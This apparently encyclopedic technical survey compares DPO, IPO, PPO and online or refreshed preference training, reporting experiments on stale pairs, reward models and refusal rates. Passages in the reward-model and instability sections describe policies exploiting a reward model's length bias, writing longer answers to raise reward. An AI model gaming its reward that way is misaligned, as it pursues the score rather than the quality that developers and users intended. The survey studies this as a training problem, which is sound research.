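For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings along each response, take the dot product of the two totals, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's total. If the chosen total is (3, 0), a rejected total of (3, 1) gives a score of 0 and one of (0, 3) gives −9. Higher scores mean more similar responses and a greater risk of displacement. The score depends on the model's own embeddings,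 so a pair can be harmless for one model and risky for another.

The effect can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. Their analysis and experiments cover pairs sampled from the model as well as pairs from existing datasets, so using on-policy pairs does not by itself prevent the effect.

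*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the fall also occurs on test data. The paper also attributes the fall to similar responses, and notes that public datasets often contain several models' answers to the same prompt. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a single gradient step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance implied by the current policy, and less likely if it is lower. For example, if a response wins 70% of its comparisons but the policy implies 80%, the next step lowers its probability.

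A fall in the chosen response's probability can also be a good sign. Song and colleagues describe a case with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The preference data compares only the first two. Suppose the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights the other way round, which would make the third response the worst.) If a model learns from the pairs that the second feature is valuable, it can infer that the third response is best. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy gives the third response 99% of the time, and the probability of the second response, the chosen one, falls from 33% to 1%.

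Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. They then ran a version with 500 responses and no shared features, so comparisons among the 250 responses in the data gave no information about the other 250. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses.

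### Measurements of initial mismatch

Two 2026 papers on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, measure the gap between preference data and a model before DPO begins. Neither tracks how the gap changes as DPO updates the policy, so they don't measure staleness.

Zhang and colleagues use a metric called implicit preference strength. A large negative value indicates a large gap between the preference pairs and the base model. They compare human-feedback pairs from the public RLHF-V dataset with two kinds that the model generated itself. In the first kind, the chosen response comes from an image with the relevant region enlarged, and the rejected response comes from an image with that region partly erased. In the second, the rejected response comes from a noisy image.

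| Source of pairs | Average strength | Standard deviation | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | −58.52 | 147.08 | 68.3% |
| Enlarged or erased region | 12.35 | 25.61 | 8.5% |
| Clean or noisy image | 45.58 | 60.56 | 44.2% |

The human-feedback pairs clearly fit the base model worse on this metric, but the comparison is biased towards the self-generated pairs because Zhang and colleagues kept only those whose log-probability margin under the reference model fell within a chosen range. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since the noisy-image pairs had the highest average but 44.2% of them had negative values. A negative value isn't necessarily a defect, because if it means that the model favours the rejected response, training on that pair could correct the mistake.

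In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of mismatch by training a Qwen3-VL model on MMPR, a dataset that other researchers had gathered for the InternVL family. Standard DPO converged slowly. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses made the loss fall quickly, then slowly, then quickly again, which they interpret as the model first adapting to the format of the data. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO gave the most stable training, the lowest final loss, and the highest share of correctly ordered pairs.

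These results suggest that initial mismatch slows DPO down, but they include only training curves, not benchmark scores. A lower loss on the stored pairs doesn't show that the model's own answers improved. The standard DPO run also used β = 0.001, so a pair needed a log-ratio gap of 1,000 to reach a margin of 1. That setting may explain some of the slow convergence.

Pairs can be unhelpful even without the mismatch. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues sampled responses from the model they were about to train. Choosing pairs by final outcome lowered the average score on three visual reasoning tests from 81.1 to 75.8, while choosing them by detailed marking criteria raised it from 81.1 to 82.7.

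## What experiments show about fixed and new responses

When PPO trains on human feedback, its reward model usually learns from preference pairs much like DPO's. If the pairs are the same, PPO's new responses add no human judgement, because the reward model that scores them was trained only on the old labels. Swamy and colleagues make this point with a result from information theory. Passing preference data through a reward model can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any, and sampling from the policy can't add any either. In theory, one could even compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the current policy.

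Yet online training has beaten offline training in most direct comparisons. This is puzzling only when a learned reward model scores the new responses, since checking them with a verifier adds new information.

### The same loss on old and new responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the responses. It isn't clear how to run PPO on a fixed dataset, so they used IPO, a relative of DPO that works with either source. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses grows, while IPO's has a target:

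$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the baseline setting, the loss is zero at a gap of 5 and rises again beyond it. (The paper's main text prints the target as β/2, but its appendix implies 1/(2β), which also fits its statement that a larger β means stronger regularisation.)

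The experiments covered four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts from OpenAI, helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues from Anthropic, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. For each dataset, the set-up was as follows:

1. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model learned from the original labels and relabelled all the pairs. It stood in for human judges, who could not have labelled every response that the experiments needed.
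2. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. In the online runs, a separate 770-million-parameter preference model, called the proxy, first learned from the relabelled pairs. The policy then kept generating pairs of responses, and the proxy picked the winners.
4. The golden model judged every policy by its win rate against a fixed, strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

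The policies started from a model fine-tuned on both responses of every pair in the four datasets, so there was little initial mismatch.

Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Longer training moves a policy further from that model and, after a certain point, makes its responses worse, so a comparison of final checkpoints would partly reflect when each run stopped. Matching divergence didn't equalize compute, because the online runs also had to generate responses and train the proxy.

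At the same divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline policies, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning favoured the offline runs, which covered several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one configuration.

These models are small by current standards, and the judge was also a neural network. But the design rules out many differences that affect a comparison of DPO with PPO, and Tang and colleagues used it to test several explanations for the gap.

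### Coverage, quality and order

The online policy might simply have seen a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps). An offline run that trains on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because it starts from the same model and makes the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again. The prompts, responses and labels were the same, but a pair generated at step 3,500 could now be used at step 10, or vice versa.

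On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was little better than training on the original fixed dataset. It therefore mattered that each pair was used while the policy was still close to the version that had produced it, and the range of responses was not enough by itself.

Mildly shuffling the dataset didn't change performance, which fell only once the shuffling passed a certain level. This suggests that training can tolerate some staleness. On Chat Arena, even a full shuffle came much closer to the online result than it did on the other tasks. Tang and colleagues caution that using the shuffled dataset wouldn't save computation, because producing it requires a complete online run.

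Another possible explanation is that the original responses were too poor to learn from. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model. They also tried pairs that mixed responses from different points in the online run:

| Source of the two responses | Close to the starting policy? | Large difference in quality by design? | Offline result |
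|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | No | Among the best |
| Starting policy and step 800 | One of them | Yes | Among the best |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Yes | Poor |
| Step 4,000 twice | Neither | No | Poor |

In these runs, preference pairs worked best when at least one response was close to what the starting model would write. When both were far from that, a large difference in quality between them didn't help. Using responses unlike the starting model's own did more harm than using low-quality ones.

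Tang and colleagues think existing theory can't predict the failure of the high-quality pairs, because they read the theory as guaranteeing a policy better than the one that generated the data. But their formula doesn't guarantee this. IPO's ideal policy maximises its win rate against the data-generating policy minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. If the data-generating policy's divergence is 10 and β = 0.1, matching that policy incurs a penalty of 1, which is as large as any possible gain in win rate. The ideal policy could then be worse than the data-generating policy even with unlimited data.

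### Good classifiers, poor writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can act as a classifier by predicting that the response with the higher log-ratio is better. Tang and colleagues asked whether offline policies wrote worse responses because they were weaker classifiers than the proxy. The proxy was more accurate, at about 70% to 90% on its training pairs, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. The proxy had an advantage because it processes both responses together, while a policy scores each one separately.

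But classification accuracy didn't predict the quality of a policy's responses. The online policies classified slightly under 50% of the original pairs correctly, no better than guessing, but produced better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost uncorrelated. The policies also couldn't reliably rank pairs of their own responses, even after online training. In theory, if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, an optimal policy would rank all such pairs correctly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

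Online training does little to make a policy a good classifier of old pairs. Once the policy learns to separate the pairs in one batch, it generates different responses, and the next batch comes from those. The offline policies trained repeatedly on the same pairs. They learned to separate the winning responses from the losing ones partly by making both less likely, and the winning responses lost more probability offline than online.

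### Losses and model sizes

Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, called Best-of-2, to find out whether the gap between online and offline training depended on comparing chosen and rejected responses. Best-of-2 fine-tunes the policy on the chosen response in each pair and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better on every task except Chat Arena, where offline training was slightly ahead at high KL divergence.

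With Best-of-2, training on a shuffled copy of the online data worked about as well as the online run. The order of the data therefore mattered much less for this plain imitation method than for IPO. This may be because imitation never directly lowers a response's probability, so it avoids the runaway updates that negative rewards can cause on old samples.

The gap between online training and training on the original fixed dataset narrowed slowly with larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, but it did not close. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of the three tasks, so the order of the data may matter less in larger models. However, these runs also used smaller batches and fewer steps to save compute, and 11 billion parameters is too small to show whether the trend continues.

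### The reward model goes stale too

Tang and colleagues also measured how a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. They compared the proxy reward model's labels with the golden model's at ten points during an online run. The proxy's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the pairs used to train the proxy, but it generally stayed above the accuracy of both online and offline policies used as classifiers. Each measurement used only 64 pairs, so at 75% accuracy its standard error is about 5 percentage points, which makes the overall decline more informative than any single value.

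This decline can partly explain why the online policies eventually got worse. If the proxy labels 85% of pairs correctly early in training but only 60% later, then 40% of the later pairs push the policy in the wrong direction, even though they are just as recent. If those errors consistently favour some feature, such as longer answers, the policy learns to exploit it. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to raise peak performance, though it would take more compute. Collecting new judgements on recent responses would address the decline more directly.

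### PPO against DPO

Tang and colleagues did not test PPO itself. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and programming, using models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model generates new pairs between rounds of training.

| Task and measure | SFT model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
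|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness compared with a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS introductory problems, 7B model | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory problems, 34B model | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
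| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and SafeRLHF results in the table are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On APPS, the model gets five attempts at each programming problem. On CodeContests, it writes 1,000 programs per problem, tests them on public examples and submits ten. When GPT-4 compared dialogue responses directly, it rated PPO's better than DPO's in 42% of cases, worse in 30% and tied in the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

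PPO did not do best in every test, although the paper's abstract states that it surpassed the other methods in all cases. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model did slightly better than PPO on APPS, and iterative DPO had a higher share of safe responses than PPO on SafeRLHF.

Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled for safety and helpfulness, to study the effect of an initial mismatch between the model and the data. They started with a model trained on Alpaca, an unrelated set of instructions. After DPO, this model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning it on safe responses from SafeRLHF before DPO raised this to 71.8%. The extra step used only safe responses, so some of the increase may come from imitating them rather than from reducing the mismatch.

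Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the share of safe responses to 80.8%. Dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. This fall is unsurprising because those were the pairs labelled for helpfulness. Generating new pairs with the model and labelling them with a reward model gave a safe share of 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

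Starting from the Alpaca model, PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning and 99.6% with it. Its safety therefore depended much less on how closely the starting model matched the preference data, but the extra fine-tuning raised its helpfulness score from 1.69 to 4.47.

A small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses gives one reason for the difference. Under DPO, the probability of a response missing from the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The coverage theorem describes this behaviour.

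PPO and DPO also differ in their losses and in how much tuning they received, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of new responses. Tuning made a large difference to PPO's results on introductory APPS problems. A basic version cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%.

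In the programming experiments, PPO's reward came from tests, so the results are also not evidence about learned reward models. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so each new program gave it new information. Standard DPO on CodeContests learned only from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset, and the model ended up writing meaningless fragments of code.

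New responses and reliable labels were also not enough for iterative DPO on APPS. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used tests to label them, but iterative DPO still scored below the SFT model at every model size. However, many of the pairs were not fully on-policy, because the chosen response was a correct program from the dataset whenever the model failed to solve a problem.

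### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a reward model learns more from the same labels because judging a response can be simpler than writing one. Similarly, checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one.

A reward model only has to score complete responses. DPO has to learn token probabilities, and the right probability for a token depends on every way in which the response could continue. Suppose β = 1 and a reference policy gives equal probability to four two-token responses:

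| Response | Reward | Weight e^r | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 2 | 7.39 | 53% |
| A, then B | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| B, then A | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |
| B, then B | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |

The reward model needs only the four rewards. The best policy starts with A 61% of the time, even though both openings lead to an average reward of 1. The right probability for that first token depends on all the continuations. Real responses have far too many continuations to list, and this problem arises at every token.

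If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, a simple reward model can be accurate with fewer labels than the policy would need. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for this reward model. DPO searches among all policies, including many that would not be optimal for any simple reward model. Shi and colleagues' example with 10 relevant features out of 1,000 illustrates a similar saving in data.

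This explanation is compatible with the proof that both methods have the same best policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, because the proof covers only the policy that best fits the data, not which functions a network learns from limited data.

Swamy and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both online and offline training. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote 25 summaries, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' summaries with human-written ones. A later version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues gives these win rates:

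| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| New pairs from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO, then new pairs from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training on new pairs from the SFT model gave results about 6 percentage points better than training on the original pairs, with the same number of updates. New pairs also improved models that had already gone through DPO. The paper calls this online DPO, although each round appears to sample all its pairs before the updates begin. This removes the initial mismatch, but the pairs can still go stale during the round.

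These tests gave less support to several other explanations. Adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the number of new pairs but barely changed the win rate, so the gain didn't come simply from having more samples. Both kinds of training used the same form of regularisation, so a weaker KL constraint in offline DPO could not explain the whole gap. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. When Swamy and colleagues used each kind of model to pick the best of N responses, the models that predicted preferences better also picked better responses as N grew.

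They then made the task of judging no simpler than the task of writing, and checked whether the benefit of new pairs disappeared:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, the policy has hardly any continuations to consider. Another round on new pairs improved on DPO by about 1 percentage point at most.
- **A reward that needs the answer.** ROUGE-L scores a summary by how many of its words appear in the same order in a human-written one. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. New pairs gave no improvement over DPO.

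Both results are consistent with the explanation, but neither rules out the alternatives. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries much better than long ones, so staleness should also matter less for the short summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summary can only roughly estimate the score, and online training would gain little from poor labels under any explanation.

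A more direct test compared reward models of different sizes. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't require a large network, though a network's size is only a rough measure of how complicated a function it has learned.

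If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with enough labels. In the first version of the paper, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points across different fractions of the dataset. Swamy and colleagues conclude that learning to write summaries directly would take far more labels than the dataset contains. They may be right, but the result doesn't test the prediction.

Another of their experiments suggests that part of the gap comes from an initial mismatch between the preference data and the model being trained. When they replaced the human preference data with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, standard DPO roughly matched training on new pairs from the SFT model. The reward model's simplicity should still have given the new pairs an advantage, but the advantage disappeared in this experiment. Training the DPO-trained model for another round on its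 own pairs still improved it.

Tang and colleagues' 128,000 shuffled pairs already had labels from a separate preference model, but offline training on them still did worse than the online run on most datasets. So although a simple judge may provide better labels, that doesn't explain why the order of the pairs mattered.

### When fixed pairs do better

New responses come only from the model itself, so they may not contain anything worth learning. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback with responses from the model in training. Both sets used the same prompts, and the same preference model, PairRM, labelled them. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following.

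| Model | Start | After fixed pairs | After its own pairs | Share of comparisons won by its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | 27.73% | 34.04% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.12% | 20.77% | 13.70% | 40% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81% | 5.97% | 4.21% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.41% | 7.24% | 4.85% | 35% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.81% | 1.28% | 1.02% | 22% |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively on instructions and preferences, gained three times as much from its own pairs as from the fixed ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the fixed pairs. Phi-2 and Qwen got slightly worse after training on their own pairs, and Pythia got worse with both. The differences for these three models are small, so Zephyr is the strongest evidence for fixed pairs.

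Zephyr did better when it trained first on the fixed pairs and then on its own pairs than when it trained on either kind twice. After a first round on the fixed pairs, a second round on them added 3.0 percentage points, while a round on its own pairs added 12.5 and brought it to 33.28%. Two rounds on its own pairs reached only 19.16%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and that high-quality examples become more useful later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. The Llama-3 responses were off-policy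 for Zephyr in both rounds, so whether the data was on-policy can't explain why they helped more in the second.

Fixed pairs had an advantage in this experiment that they lacked in the comparisons by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues. UltraFeedback contains responses from other models, many of them stronger than Zephyr, so it includes answers that Zephyr would rarely or never write. The results show that the benefit of good examples from other models can outweigh the harm from initial mismatch, but not that the same responses would be more useful when stale.

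They also seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that high-quality pairs from a distant policy hardly helped. The difference may be due to variety, since Tang and colleagues' pairs came from a single policy late in training, while UltraFeedback mixes responses from many models. But the studies also used different models, losses and tests, so this explanation is a guess.

Sun and colleagues propose a check for choosing between the two sources. The preference model compares the policy's own responses with the fixed ones for the same prompts, and training uses whichever set wins more often. The last column of the table shows the results. (The paper's formula counts the fixed responses' wins, but its algorithm and its interpretation of the scores require counting the policy's wins.) In the first round, the check picked the better source for all five models.

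The check was wrong about Zephyr after a first round of training on its own pairs. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of comparisons, but the fixed pairs still raised its score by 8.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for new ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which had a length-adjusted win rate of only 46% against the fixed ones. PairRM's raw preferences may therefore have partly rewarded length. If so, the check would favour a model that had only learned to write longer responses.

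## Refreshing the pairs during DPO

The DPO loss works with any two responses to the same prompt, so developers can replace the pairs as training continues without changing the loss. The model then generates responses during training, as in PPO and GRPO, but it still learns by comparing a chosen response with a rejected one.

### One loop for every interval

Refreshed DPO needs a generator, which is a copy of the policy that only samples responses. Training repeats these steps:

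1. The software copies the policy's current weights to the generator.
2. The generator samples several responses, say eight, to each prompt in the next batch.
3. A labeller scores them. The best becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. If all the scores are equal, the software skips the prompt.
4. The policy and the reference policy compute the log-probabilities of both responses, and the software updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.
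5. After S updates, the loop returns to step 1. Until then, it returns to step 2.

The versions of DPO in the table differ only in the interval S.

| Version | Interval S | Oldest pairs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO on the starting model's pairs | Infinite | As old as the run |
| Iterative DPO | At least one pass through the prompts, such as 1,000 updates | 999 updates |
| Semi-online DPO | Usually much shorter, such as 10 or 100 updates | 9 or 99 updates |
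| Online DPO | 1 update | 0 updates |

With S = 100, the pairs are 49.5 updates old on average, according to a formula in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), which studies the same kind of interval in GRPO.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to refresh the pairs. They consider a prompt with one best response and n worse ones. Each round compares two different responses, and training brings the loss to zero on every comparison so far. Suppose the current policy gives one bad response a probability of 90%, but the pairs come from a fixed policy that produces it only 0.1% of the time. After 50 rounds, there is at least a 90% chance that some policy with zero loss still gives the best response a probability of 10% or less. If the pairs come from the current policy instead,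 the bad response soon appears and loses a comparison. After more than n + 1 rounds, the policy produces only the best response.

The second result doesn't give a practical number of rounds, because n is astronomically large for real responses and training never reaches zero loss. It still shows a useful mechanism, in which a policy's common mistakes appear in its own samples and a labeller can mark them down.

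### How often the pairs need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues varied S while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on general instructions. The starting model generated the pairs for their offline runs, so the data matched the model when training began. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three mathematics tests, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
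|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, S = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, S = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO, S = 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO raised Math500 accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, while the methods that generated new responses during training raised it by 9.8 to 11.5 points. Refreshing the pairs every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. The standard errors reflect the randomness of sampling 50 solutions per problem, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

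For general instructions, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges.

| Training | GPT-4-1106 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% (1.3) | 32.0% (1.6) |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% (1.5) | 39.4% (1.7) |
| Semi-online DPO, S = 10 | 81.6% (1.0) | 61.1% (1.6) |
| Semi-online DPO, S = 5 | 78.7% (1.2) | 58.5% (1.5) |
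| Online DPO, S = 1 | 83.1% (1.0) | 62.8% (1.5) |
| GRPO | 75.2% (1.2) | 59.1% (1.4) |

(The paper's own table appears to have two column headings swapped. The GPT-4o column here follows a later table in the paper, which repeats two of the values under a consistent heading.)

The gap between offline and refreshed training is much larger here than on mathematics. S again has little effect on AlpacaEval, but it can matter more on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction-following. With GPT-4o as the judge, S = 10 scored 43.0 and online DPO scored 50.4, with 95% confidence intervals of about two points either way. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, the scores were almost equal, at 59.4 and 60.1.

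Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of staleness. In the mathematics runs, the reference policy moved along with the generator in semi-online and online DPO but stayed fixed in offline DPO, so the refreshed runs were also less restrained. In the instruction runs, the reference policy stayed fixed throughout, but training used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 updates of 32 pairs each. If the offline run stored one pair per prompt, it trained on the same 1,000 pairs up to 48 times, while the online run could train on up to 48,000 different pairs. Some of the offline run's disadvantage may therefore come from repetition.

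The size of the prompt set may also help explain why S = 100 was enough for mathematics. With 64 pairs per update, 100 updates use about 6,400 problems out of more than 250,000, so few problems repeat before the next refresh. In the instruction runs, the same interval would cover every prompt about three times. Lanchantin and colleagues found S = 100 too unstable there and tried only 5 and 10. The instruction runs also used β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets the policy move further from its reference.

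Another likely reason is that a correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct, so the verifier's label on an old pair is still right, even though the pair may contain little information about the policy's current mistakes. Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling did no harm is consistent with this. These experiments don't show where the limit lies for mathematics, because the next interval after 100 was infinity.

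### What made training unstable

Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged suddenly even when they refreshed the pairs. They reduced these failures by raising epsilon, a setting of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus epsilon. With an epsilon of 10^−8, a steady gradient of 10^−6 produces 99% of a full-size step, even though a gradient that small may be mostly noise. With an epsilon of 10^−4, which they used for the mathematics runs, the same gradient produces about 1% of a full-size step.

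On mathematics, response lengths could also collapse. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones. In unstable runs, its answers became extremely short, and the reward on validation problems fell. This was more likely when the reference policy stayed fixed and when the team sped up training. In stable runs, the answers gradually got longer.

The instruction runs had the opposite problem, because the reward model gave long responses higher scores and the policy learned to write longer ones to raise its reward. In response, the team chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward, which avoids the worst ones but leaves the reward model's bias in the training labels.

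On mathematics, the policy's next-token probabilities also became concentrated on fewer tokens in every setting except offline DPO. That exception may be an artefact of measuring the probabilities on the rollouts, which in offline DPO came from the starting model and could not reflect changes in the policy. Refreshed DPO needs variety because eight nearly identical responses rarely contain a useful pair. Adding a reward for variety did not reliably stop it from declining.

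Two other changes made little difference on mathematics. The first added a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, a common remedy when those responses become less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues think it did not help because the chosen responses lost little probability in their runs. The second paired every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each at random.

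### Moving the reference policy

When the software refreshes the generator, it can also refresh the reference policy, which changes the objective. Each interval then starts a new DPO problem from the policy the last one produced. If the reference stays fixed, the optimum stays the same however often the pairs change.

In the earlier example, with a good answer of reward 1, a bad answer of reward 0 and β = 1, the best policy from an even start gives the good answer 73% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference and training reaches the optimum again, the figure rises to 88%, and after a third round to 95%. In general, K complete rounds lead to the same policy as one round with β divided by K. Updating the reference therefore lets the policy drift away from the starting model, although each round limits how fast it drifts.

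With S = 1, a reference policy that moves with the generator is identical to the current policy at every update. Both log-ratios are then zero, every pair has a weight of one half, and the update follows

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

GRPO pushes in the same direction if its group contains just these two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, because the correct response gets a positive advantage and the incorrect one gets a negative advantage of the same size. Lanchantin and colleagues list these settings for their online DPO runs on mathematics, so it's not surprising that the results were close to GRPO's. The methods still differed in how many responses they trained on and how they weighted problems of different difficulty.

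This equivalence makes the length collapses harder to explain. A fixed reference should keep the policy near its starting point, yet training was more stable when the reference moved. The team suspects that the uneven distribution of response lengths was a major cause. That explains why lengths could collapse, but not why moving the reference helped.

### Who labels the new pairs

Refreshing the pairs requires new preference labels throughout training, whereas standard DPO needs labels only once. People can label new pairs between the rounds of iterative DPO, but online DPO produces too many pairs, too quickly, for people to label. A run of 12,000 updates with 128 pairs each, the scale of the summarisation experiment in the next paragraph, needs about 1.5 million comparisons.

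Guo and colleagues replaced the people with a language model, in a method they call online AI feedback (OAIF). The policy, a small version of PaLM 2, wrote two responses to each prompt. A larger version of PaLM 2 judged the pair in both possible orders, so that a preference for whichever came first would cancel out. The policy then made one DPO update, which means that S was 1. Human raters compared the results with standard DPO:

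| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Standard DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On the summaries, standard DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising. Two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, gained about as much as DPO, or more, from switching to online training.

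These results support the OAIF method as a whole more than they support fresh pairs alone, because the comparison changed the labeller, the initial mismatch and the staleness all at once. Standard DPO learned from human labels on other models' responses, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2's labels on its own responses. The change of labeller is a reason for caution because *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all of the improvement from the AI-feedback stage in such pipelines to the use of a weaker model at an earlier stage.

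A language model can also score each response instead of choosing between two. Scores record how much better one response is than another, which a preference does not. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI preferences did. Its method fine-tunes the policy on its own responses, giving more weight to the better ones, and it outperformed OAIF.

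Labelling by instruction lets developers change what they reward without collecting data. When Guo and colleagues told the labeller to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 to about 40 tokens, and the responses were still better than the SFT model's.

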